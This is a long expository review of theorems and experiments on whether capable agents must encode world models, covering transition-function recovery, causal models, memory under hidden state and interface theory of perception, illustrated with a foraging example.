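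The principle is narrow as a selection theorem. It applies to controllers that bring their errors to zero, but selection may produce agents that only keep their errors small. The copy it requires covers only what happens while everything goes well, not how to recover from a bad state. The copy can't cover a random signal either, because a controller running on its own can't follow one. Wonham says the result captures only a "primitive" intelligence and leaves learning and adaptation open.

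Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that systems without any model can also meet the definition. In Thobani's example, high and low waves alternate every hour on a beach. The first wave either throws a radioactive rock far up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and it stays there. The rock's position and its decay, which marks the hours, together correspond one to one with the state of the waves. The rock satisfies the conditions of the theorem but controls nothing. Thobani concludes that a model must make predictions the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

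### Recovering the transition function from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues rule out cases like the rock by requiring far more competence, and they specify in advance what the agent must have learned, which is the transition function.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The transition probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. This last condition excludes irreversible events such as death. The agent is a deterministic policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action.

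A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, perhaps while taking a particular action. A sequence of $n$ such goals has depth $n$. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could succeed either by carrying out each step of a repair in order or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable probability. If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.04$ must achieve it at least 48% of the time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to hidden states and randomised policies.

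To find the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, an experimenter gives the agent a goal with two alternatives and watches its first move. If the agent opens with $a$, it must then try the transition $N$ times and succeed at most $k$ times. If it opens with another action $b$, it must succeed more than $k$ times in $N$ attempts. It returns to $s$ between attempts, which it can always do eventually. The agent can't influence the result of taking $a$ in $s$, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the agent can affect its chance of meeting the goal only by choosing between the two alternatives.

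For the forager's earlier bets on how often the beetle stays put in ten waits, the odds are as follows.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ stays | Chance of more than $k$ | Best bet | Bets open to an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | more than 7 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | more than 8 | more than 8 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most 9 | either |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | at most 10 | at most 10 |

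A forager that succeeds only half as often as it could may or may not switch at 9, but it must switch by 10, so we can still infer from its choices that the probability is 0.9 or 1.

In general, call the switch point $k^*$ and the number of successes $X$. The agent's choices on either side of the switch show that $P(X \le k^*)$ and $P(X \ge k^*)$ are both at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. When $\delta$ is zero this fraction is one half, and $k^*$ is the median of the distribution. When $\delta$ is larger, $k^*$ can drift away from the middle, but Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, keeps $k^*/N$ close to $P$. Since $N$ attempts make a goal of depth $2N+1$, the error in terms of depth is

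$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### How much of the dynamics the agent must know

With a failure rate of 0.04, the bound gives these largest possible errors:

| True probability $P$ | Depth 50 | Depth 500 | Depth 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

Greater goal depth can make up for lower reliability. An agent that achieves goals of depth 500 at only a tenth of the best possible rate must know a probability of 0.5 to within 0.10. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves goals of depth 50 at 96% of the best possible rate ($\delta = 0.04$).

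For a rare event, however, such as a one-in-a-hundred transition, the possible error at depth 50 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could behave as if the event never happened and still meet the standard. To bring the possible error down to a tenth of the probability, it would have to handle goals of depth about 20,000. Selection might still teach an animal about a rare predator, because one mistake could be very harmful, but general competence at reaching goals does not guarantee such learning.

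The bound is uninformative at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their first action. To be optimal at these goals, an agent only needs to know which action is likeliest to reach each set of states. If all actions had the same effects, every policy would be optimal whether those effects had a probability of 0.01 or 0.99, so an observer could not infer the probability from the policy. Even when one action is better, the agent's choice shows only that it is likelier to reach the goal, not how likely.

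When the stakes varied, the forager's single decisions about logs did depend on exact probabilities, because each weighed the chance of finding a beetle against a known stake, whereas the myopic goals in this theorem compare only one unknown chance with another. Longer goals add a fixed quantity through repetition, since the agent has to compare a transition's frequency with a definite number, $k$ out of $N$. The agent therefore needs to know a probability when it has to compare it with a fixed quantity, and long sequences of sub-goals are one way to create that comparison.

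Richens and colleagues tested whether they could recover a model from agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most 5 next states. They trained ten agents for each amount of random experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. The bets were simpler than those in the proof, and had the agent choose between a transition succeeding many times in a row and failing a few times in a row. In the forager's case, 50 stays in a row have a probability of about 0.005, which falls between the probabilities of two crossings in a row (0.01) and three (0.001). Treating 50 stays as equally likely as 2.5 crossings, the midpoint, gives an estimate of 0.894 for the probability of staying, which is actually 0.9.

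At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. For the most experienced agents, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and deeper goals brought no further improvement. The recovery procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, a case in which the theorem gives no guarantee. But each agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it, although the procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can extract a model, but it doesn't test whether one arises in an agent trained only for performance.

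Richens and colleagues conclude from the theorem that no training method can produce agents that generalise to long tasks without learning a world model, contrary to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour does not require one. They also suggest that the theorem could explain how abilities such as imagination and causal reasoning arose in nature. An animal that had to solve simple either-or navigation tasks on its first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill it, would need a world model that could also support those abilities.

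The claim about training follows from the theorem if "generalise" means meeting the standard on the proof's goals. Those goals are unusual because the agent must bet on how often an event will happen in a long series of trials, and an agent that bets well on frequencies must in some sense know them. An agent trained to reach one chamber of a burrow never has to make such bets. The suggestion about animals is weaker, since few animals face such explicit bets and no animal lives in an environment where it can undo every mistake. Richens and colleagues note that other sets of tasks could probably support the same conclusion. How far the theorem applies to natural selection depends largely on whether those sets include ordinary tasks such as finding food and avoiding predators.

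### Changed environments and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, earlier proved a related result about agents that must handle changes in their environment. They represent the environment as a causal model, a network with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. A change in the environment is an *intervention*, which alters some variables from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

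Suppose half the logs in a forest have moss on them, and there is a beetle under 80% of the mossy logs and 20% of the bare ones. Moss might attract beetles, or beetles might fertilise the moss. A forager doesn't need to know which while the forest stays unchanged, because it can use the correlation to choose which logs to turn. Then a gardener spreads moss over every log. If moss attracts beetles, 80% of the logs will now have a beetle under them, but if beetles fertilise moss, the figure will still be 50%. If turning a log uses as much energy as 0.6 of a beetle provides, the forager should turn every log in the first case and none in the second.

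The behaviour of a forager that adapts correctly to such changes reveals which causal structure it has learned. Suppose that turning a log reduces its reward by 0.4, and that the gardener adds moss everywhere and also removes all the beetles with probability $1-q$. As $q$ rises from zero, turning logs becomes worthwhile at $q = 0.5$ if moss attracts beetles, since $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, but only at $q = 0.8$ if beetles fertilise moss. Richens and Everitt's proof likewise uses mixtures of interventions to locate the points where the best policy changes.

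They show that if an agent has an optimal policy for every such mixture, its policies determine the causal network and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of the results, not their average. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that, to control an outcome under all kinds of disturbance, the agent must know how the outcome's direct causes affect it, then what affects those causes, and so on. If the agent has a small regret instead of none, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

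The result assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables on which its utility depends. This is true of an image classifier, but not of a forager that disturbs beetles. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents must learn the causal model even when their actions do change the environment. In both cases, the agent has to respond well to a very large set of interventions, and a training process would somehow have to reward that ability even though it can present only some of them.

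Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If the amounts of moss and beetles in a forest change each season, the transition function gives the probability of every combination next season, which is all a forager needs to plan for any goal there. Almost any such set of probabilities is consistent with moss affecting beetles or beetles affecting moss, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which is true. It needs to know the causal direction only when something outside the usual dynamics, such as a gardener, directly changes only one of them.

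The difference is smaller for an agent with a wide range of actions. If the forager could spread moss itself, the transition function would include what happened to the beetles afterwards. Selection in a stable world with many goals therefore favours agents that know what their own actions do, while selection across many changing worlds favours agents that also know about causes they cannot manipulate.

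### A model in the policy and a model in use

Even if all these theorems are correct, an agent need not use the model that its policy contains. Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" so broadly that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the theorem proves that a model is "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

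A lookup table illustrates the objection. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 250 attempts at each transition, the proof requires about half a million bets. An agent could store the answer to every bet, along with a list of 400 moves for getting from any state to any other. It would pass every query without containing any number that represented a probability.

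But for each transition, the answers in such a table are "more than $k$" up to some value of $k$ and "at most $k$" from there on. The shortest way to store them is to record the value where they change, and dividing that value by 250 gives an estimate of the transition probability. Compressing the table therefore produces the transition function. As in Wentworth's theorem, a limit on memory could lead the agent to replace stored answers with a model, but without such a limit it has no need to.

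A table is also impossible if the agent must handle every goal. In the same environment, a goal of depth 1 can be any set of the 100 state-action pairs, and there are more than $10^{30}$ such sets. An agent that is competent at all of them must compute its actions from something much smaller than a table. Some of its information about the environment therefore probably takes a compact form that serves many goals, although it might be spread through the agent's computations in a way that no one would recognise as a model.

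Researchers can test whether an agent uses such information by intervening on its activations, but Richens and colleagues warn that this test may be circular. In their view, given an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, requiring the agent to adapt sensibly to these interventions comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This concern is justified if researchers assume that the agent will adapt, but it is weaker if they measure whether its behaviour changes, because the behaviour might stay the same.

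## The case that hidden information requires memory that tracks the environment

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that see the full state of their environment. Such an agent must know how the environment changes, but it never has to infer the current state. When part of the state is hidden, the agent's history can contain information that its current observation lacks. Several recent results are meant to show that a successful agent must keep some of this information in memory.

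### What the older theory proves

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, divide an agent into two parts. A state estimator updates the belief state after every action and observation, and a policy chooses the next action from the belief state alone. If the agent holds belief state $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its new probability for state $s'$ is

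$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)},$$

where $T$ is the transition function and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ on arriving in $s'$.

In their example, a robot moves along a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At first the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three cells that aren't the goal. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and doesn't see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot has probably been at the east end all along.

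A correctly computed belief state is a *sufficient statistic* for the agent's history, meaning that no further detail about the past would increase the agent's expected reward. An optimal agent can therefore choose its actions using only the belief state, but other designs might do equally well. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a controller with a finite number of memory states can sometimes replace the belief calculation.

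Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* gives an example where very little memory is enough. The environment has two states that look identical. In one, action A gives a reward of 1 and switches the state, while action B gives −1 and changes nothing. In the other, the two actions swap roles. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, an agent that sees the state can get 10 in total. One that always takes the same action gets at best −8, and one that tosses a coin each time gets 0 on average. But an agent that remembers only its last action can alternate between A and B and get at least 8.

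The alternating agent has no state estimator and remembers only its last action. After its first move, that single bit identifies the state, because action A always leaves the environment in the same state, wherever it started. The agent therefore has an accurate belief state even though nothing in it computes one. A proof of necessity has to show that every agent whose memory fails to separate certain histories will lose reward, whatever mechanism the agent uses.

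### Prediction tests posed as bets

Nayebi proves a result of this kind. A *test* is a fixed sequence of actions and a set of possible outcomes. For example, the actions might be waiting a minute and then turning over the left log, and the outcome might be finding the beetle. The agent bets on whether one of those outcomes will occur, carries out the actions, and succeeds if it bet correctly. The bet has no effect on the environment.

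Let $p$ be the probability of the outcome given the agent's history, and let the margin $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ measure how far the bet is from a coin toss. The better bet succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its normalised regret is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{2m}{\tfrac12 + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

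At a margin of 0.3, the last factor is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

Now take two histories that end in the same observation. After one, the outcome has a probability of at least 0.8, and after the other, at most 0.2. An agent that aliases them has to bet the same way after both. If it bets "yes" with probability $q$, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ in one case and $q$ in the other. These add up to 1 whatever $q$ is, so its regret averages at least 0.75/2 = 0.375 over the two histories. If the evaluation draws pairs of histories and tests at random, and such merged cases carry a weight of 0.2, the agent's average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. In general,

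$$\bar\delta \ge q_{\text{alias}} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest margin that counts as confident and $q_{\text{alias}}$ is the weight of merged cases that need opposite confident bets. An agent with a lower average regret must be keeping more of these histories apart. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this one doesn't assume that the agent is exactly optimal or that its memory is as small as possible.

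How much the forager loses by merging "last seen left" and "last seen right" depends on the age of the sighting:

| Minutes since the sighting | Probability that the beetle is still on that side | Average regret from merging the two histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Selection would therefore strongly favour remembering a recent sighting, but the advantage almost disappears after 20 minutes.

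Richens and colleagues require the agent to meet a standard on every goal, whereas Nayebi limits only its average regret, so the agent may do badly on some tests. Limiting the average is closer to what training rewards, but it gives little assurance about rare tests. Suppose 98% of a forager's tests are about food, 2% are about predators, and its average regret is 0.01. At a margin of 0.3, Nayebi's bound limits merged cases to about 3% of the food tests. The same calculation gives a limit of 133% for the predator tests, so all of them could be merged cases.

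### From the likelier outcome to the probability

A fair bet reveals only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. The forager should bet on the left log whether its probability is 0.82 or 0.55. Nayebi proves that even a complete record of optimal bets may reveal only which outcome is more likely. The proof uses an environment that starts in a random hidden state, 0 or 1, and then displays that number forever. If the probability of 0 is 0.6, the best bet on every possible test is the same as if it were 0.9.

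To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of success $\lambda$. With ten lotteries, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a forager that gives the left log 0.82 prefers the log to the eight lowest and the lottery in the other two cases. The fraction 8/10 is then an estimate of its probability. For $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of such estimates is at most

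$$2\bar\delta_K + \frac{1}{4K^2},$$

where $\bar\delta_K$ is the average regret over all the lotteries. The lotteries play the same part as the varied effort of turning logs, which made every error in a belief costly.

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. The guarantee weakens quickly as regret rises. An average regret of 0.05 allows a typical error of up to 0.32, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires regret below about 0.004. An agent can therefore perform well on these bets with only a rough idea of the probabilities.

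Knowing the probability for the present moment is also different from knowing the dynamics. To recover the dynamics, Nayebi needs a set of core tests, the same tests again after every possible action and observation, and enough sufficiently different histories to compare. The environment must also allow each later prediction to be a fixed linear combination of the present ones. The forager's case works like this. Two minutes after a sighting on the left, it gives the left log 0.82, and it expects this to be 0.756 after another minute's wait. After a sighting on the right, the figures are 0.18 and 0.244. If $x$ is the chance that a beetle on the left stays there and $y$ the chance that one on the right crosses over, then

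$$0.82x + 0.18y = 0.756, \qquad 0.18x + 0.82y = 0.244,$$

which gives $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.1$. If the two later predictions are each off by 0.01 in opposite directions, $x$ changes by about 0.016. With sightings ten minutes old, the two histories support nearly the same belief, and the same errors change $x$ by about 0.09.

Even tests like these cannot answer some questions about the environment. Suppose a hidden coin decides where the beetle goes next. In one world the forager's action makes no difference, and in another it reverses the result of the coin. In both worlds, each action leads to each log half the time, so the two worlds give the same predictions. They differ only in what would have happened if the forager had acted otherwise, and Nayebi shows that the transition function does not in general determine the answers to such questions.

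Nayebi concludes that "necessity is task-relative". If every test is a choice of the likelier log, the agent needs to remember only which log is likelier. If the same test has opposite answers under two hidden regimes, such as a wet season and a dry one, the agent's memory must track the regime. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and neither makes distinctions that the tests don't require, their memories separate the same histories, up to a relabelling. This would be a reason to expect similar internal structure in agents of different designs if training removed surplus distinctions, but in general nothing makes trained agents discard them.

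### Hidden states and agents that randomise

Nayebi's hidden-information tests concern what the agent will observe. Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* instead recovers the transition function of the hidden states, by extending the theorem for fully observed environments.

That theorem assumed an agent that doesn't randomise. If the agent may randomise, an experimenter has to look at which of two bets it favours rather than which one it makes. For a transition of probability $P$ and bets about $n$ attempts, the error is then at most

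$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but the guarantee is weaker, especially for unreliable agents. These are the limits for a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 501, which allow 250 attempts:

| Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest error, no randomising | Largest error, randomising allowed |
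|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | no guarantee |

The guarantee ends at 0.5 because an agent with no information about the environment can always achieve at least half the best possible success rate by tossing a coin to choose between the two bets.

Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent can't observe the full state. This is surprising, since it covers environments where every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. The bound still holds because the goals have no deadline and refer to the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Only the opening bet requires any knowledge. After that, moving at random is an optimal way to carry out the bet, because the agent will eventually return to the right state and take the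 right action as often as the goal requires.

The theorem therefore implies that the agent has information about the dynamics, but not that it tracks its current state. Cifuentes also points out that the theorem fails if the goals refer to observations. When every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without knowing any transition probability. A time penalty might also undermine the proof, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. Goals about hidden states are not absurd, since an animal's survival can depend on facts it never observes, but the bets are at least as artificial as those in the original theorem.

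A further result assumes less of agents that observe their environment fully and don't randomise. Goals that offer only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the transition function, and the error falls in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

### ForkWorld

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, replace bets with ordinary tasks. Their agent acts under one of several hidden conditions, which it must infer from what happens to it. Suppose good policies reach the same place under two conditions that require different actions there. If one agent is close enough to optimal under both conditions, its memory there must tend to differ between them.

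For example, suppose every good policy passes through the place, a wrong action there lowers the total reward by at least 0.5, and the agent falls short of the best possible total by 0.05 under each condition. If we ignore discounting, the agent can take the wrong action at most 0.05/0.5 = 10% of the time. The total variation distance between its memory distributions under the two conditions is therefore at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the conditions are equally common, an observer who saw only the agent's memory could identify the condition at least 90% of the time.

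Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent sees its position and which end it should reach. In half the episodes, the up and down actions are secretly swapped. Moving along the corridor doesn't reveal the swap, but a single vertical move does, and the agent can still turn back before it reaches the wrong end. A memoryless agent that always makes the same move in the same place can succeed at most half the time.

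Yamin and colleagues trained six kinds of agent by Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, with eight runs of each. They gave the condition to one agent without memory and one recurrent agent, to show what was achievable. They then trained a linear probe to identify the condition from each network's activations at the fork. They also trained a small neural network, the decoder, to predict the next position from those activations and the chosen action.

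| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on later visits to the fork | Decoder error at the fork | Error if one always guesses the commonest next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and past actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
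| No memory, told the condition | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, told the condition | 0.78 | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance for any of the four agents that were not told the condition, because they had no evidence of it yet. On later visits it identified the condition 97 to 100% of the time for the agents with memory.

The gap between 0.19 and 0.88 overstates how much memory helps in this task, because a memoryless agent that committed to one arm would score 0.50. Yamin and colleagues attribute the 0.19 to contradictory training signals, which left the agent undecided at the fork until time ran out. The agents with memory also scored below the memoryless agent that was told the condition, which scored 1.00. An agent can always test one vertical move and turn back if necessary, so missing information does not explain this shortfall.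 The recurrent agent that was told the condition also scored only 0.78, which suggests that recurrent networks were harder to train here. With eight runs each, the differences among the agents with memory could be due to chance.

Strictly, the theorem's assumptions can't hold in ForkWorld for an agent that has to discover the condition. The theorem compares that agent with one that already knows the condition, and an uninformed first choice at the fork loses more than the theorem allows. The experiment therefore illustrates the reasoning but doesn't test the theorem.

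The probe results are also consistent with the agent representing something simpler than "swapped". An agent that always tries "up" first only has to remember which side of the fork it has just come back from. Yamin and colleagues compared the recurrent networks with a memoryless network, but not with untrained recurrent networks, which might also retain the last position.

The decoder is even weaker evidence for a model of the dynamics. A second theorem shows that the local transition probabilities can be recovered from memory if the memory holds enough information to value every action under a rich family of one-step prediction goals. But the theorem assumes such a memory rather than deriving it from good performance, and the ForkWorld agents had only two goals. The decoder could also learn most of the rules itself. Given the chosen action and one bit for the condition, it can learn from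 its own training examples where "up" leads. This is probably how it reached zero error for the agents that were told the condition.

### How little memory can be enough

In ForkWorld, one remembered bit is enough for perfect success, and a window of three observations did as well as recurrence. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest memory that can reproduce a given expert's behaviour. In one task, a robot sees which of two ways to grasp an object and which of two slots to put it in, and then has to wait. It doesn't need either fact while waiting, but it will need both later and won't see them again, so it must remember two bits until it grasps the object, one until it places it, and none afterwards.

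The required memory need not grow with the complexity of the environment. In another of their tasks, an object has one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass changes how the robot's arm moves but never which action the expert chooses, and the trained networks carried at most 0.1 bits in memory while grasping. When the expert's choices depended only on which quarter of the range a hidden number fell in, the networks carried about two bits, however many values the number could take. A network trained to identify the hidden mass itself used up to 8.7 bits. These networks learned by imitation, with a penalty on the information in their memory, so agents trained on reward alone might well remember more. Still, the experiments show that good behaviour can require remembering a hidden fact without requiring a detailed model of the process behind it.

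Some of the memory can be outside the agent. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a folded page shows that someone has already opened the book there. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one of its observations can be removed without losing information about what comes next. In their experiments, agents searched a grid for a goal. A simple agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action that saw no path. This is only indirect evidence about memory of the past, because the experiments measured capacity by the number of learned weights, and a visible path gives directions as well as a record.

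Nayebi's theorem is compatible with this because it only compares histories that end in the same observation. If the forager scratches the log when it sees the beetle run underneath, "last seen left" and "last seen right" end in different observations, so the theorem doesn't require the forager to remember where it last saw the beetle.

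## The case that selection favours useful models over accurate ones

Some researchers argue that selection can favour false representations over true ones, which is a stronger claim than that good behaviour needs no detailed model. An agent can represent only so much, and capacity used for accuracy for its own sake is unavailable for representing the things that determine its success. Cognitive scientists have made this argument about perception, and reinforcement learning researchers have made a similar one about models of an environment's dynamics.

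### Interface theory

In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop. An icon lets the user open or delete a file, but its position on the screen doesn't show where the file is on the disk. On their view, the objects we see are icons of this kind, and even space and time may be part of the desktop.

Perception affects evolution only through its effects on fitness. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that fitness depends on the organism, its condition and the type of action, as well as on the state of the world. A thirsty animal needs some water but can drown in too much, so an animal that correctly ranks pools by size may rank them badly as places to drink.

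In the models behind the theory, a perceptual strategy assigns one of a few percepts to each amount of a resource. The strategy is *veridical*, or truthful, if the percepts preserve the order of the amounts, so that every amount the organism sees as green is larger than every amount it sees as red, or the reverse. An *interface* strategy groups the amounts by their payoff instead. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) simulated contests between such strategies. In a typical game, two organisms take turns picking territories, and the more successful strategy spreads. Interface strategies usually drove veridical ones to extinction. Hoffman's shorter article, also called *The Interface Theory of Perception*, concludes that veridical perceptions are never fitter than payoff-tuned perceptions of equal complexity, and generally less fit.

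### A payoff that peaks in the middle

Suppose a forager looks for beetles under logs whose dampness runs from 1 to 11, with every level equally common. Beetles avoid very dry and very wet logs, so the forager's payoffs for levels 1 to 11 are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The numbers come from *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022). The forager finds two logs at random and can turn over only one. It perceives each log as either red or green and picks the one whose colour has the higher average payoff, or chooses at random if the colours match.

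If the forager sees levels 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red, green logs are worth 17.6 on average and red ones 4. At least one of the two logs is green in 85 cases out of 121, so the forager earns

$$\frac{85 \times 17.6 + 36 \times 4}{121} \approx 13.6.$$

If a forager sees levels 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green, the average payoff is 9.2 for red and 11 for green, and it earns 10.6. That is only slightly more than the 10.2 it would earn by choosing without looking. The best order-preserving division, between levels 3 and 4, earns 11.9. The interface forager can't tell a dry log from a wet one, but it chooses between logs better than its rivals do.

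*Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, by the philosopher Martínez, finds a larger gap in a version with four percepts and a choice among three resources. The payoff follows a bell curve with a maximum of 1. The best veridical strategy earns 0.48, and the best interface strategy earns 0.67. Part of this gap comes from a rule that the agent must take the resource with the highest-ranked percept, so a veridical agent that ranks bananas from green to black takes black ones over yellow ones. The gap would be smaller if the agent could prefer a percept from the middle of its scale.

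### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

In those games, the competitors divide the world into percepts differently. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two strategies that receive the same percepts but use them differently. Organisms using either strategy know how likely each state of the world is, how states produce percepts and what each state is currently worth. The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state behind each percept and chooses the percept whose most probable state is worth most. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

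In their example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3. The food worth 20 makes up a seventh of what the organism meets, and the others make up three-sevenths each. Each food produces one of two stimuli, say a sweet smell or a sour one. The food worth 4 smells sweet three-quarters of the time, and each of the others smells sour three-quarters of the time.

| Smell | Chance that the food is worth 20, 4 or 3 | Most probable food | Average payoff |
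|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 1/13, 9/13, 3/13 | the one worth 4 | 5.0 |
| Sour | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 | the one worth 3 | 6.6 |

The Truth organism compares 4 with 3 and chooses the sweet food, which pays less on average. Fitness-only chooses the sour one.

Fitness-only picks the best average by definition, so Truth can at most match it. The proof therefore turns on how often the two strategies prefer the same percept. For $n$ percepts, Prakash and colleagues put the chance of agreement at $2/(n-1)$, across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. Fitness-only then strictly dominates with probability at least

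$$\frac{n-3}{n-1},$$

which is 78% for 10 percepts and 98% for 100.

The two strategies should agree more often than this estimate implies, because it treats their preferences as independent. Both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities, so their preferences are related, especially when perception is precise. If only one state can produce each percept, the most probable state is the only possible one, and the strategies never differ. They also rarely differ if the states behind a percept are all similar and similar states have similar payoffs. The theorem, however, allows payoffs to vary arbitrarily between states.

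The result is also weaker evidence against world models than its name suggests. To get 6.6, Fitness-only needs the probability of each food given the smell, which is a belief state. Truth keeps only the most likely food. The theorem therefore favours acting on a whole belief state over acting on a best guess, as decision theory predicts.

Selection could instead give the organism a fixed liking for sour smells, without encoding any probabilities. If the best food then lost its value, the sweet smell would be worth 3.5 on average and the sour one 2.6. An organism that had the probabilities could switch at once, while one with the fixed liking would keep choosing the worse food. Prakash and colleagues extend their theorem to changing payoffs, arguing that both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. The extension covers an organism that recalculates its averages, but not one that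 only inherited them.

To compare the two strategies on equal terms, Prakash and colleagues assume that organisms infer states of the objective world, though they don't believe this. In their own account, the inference takes place among perceptual representations, which need not share any structure with the world.

### One sense, many payoffs

Hoffman and Singh noted that an organism may have several payoff functions. They saw no principled reason why serving more of them should make perception truthful, but they left the question open until someone modelled it. Berke and colleagues supply a reason. For example, a frog may need moderately salty pools for its eggs and fresh water for the most nutritious fly larvae. If very fresh and very salty pools look the same to it because both kill its eggs, it can't tell which ones have the best food.

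The forager faces the same problem if it also needs dry material to line its nest. Suppose a log is worth 25 for lining at levels 1 to 5 and nothing if it is wetter. The forager knows which task it is doing, both tasks are equally common, and it picks between two random logs as before.

| What the forager can tell apart | Earned on beetles | Earned on lining | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
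| Levels 4–8 from the rest | 13.6 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| Levels 1–3 from 4–11 | 11.9 | 15.1 | 13.5 |
| Levels 1–5 from 6–11 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 14.1 |
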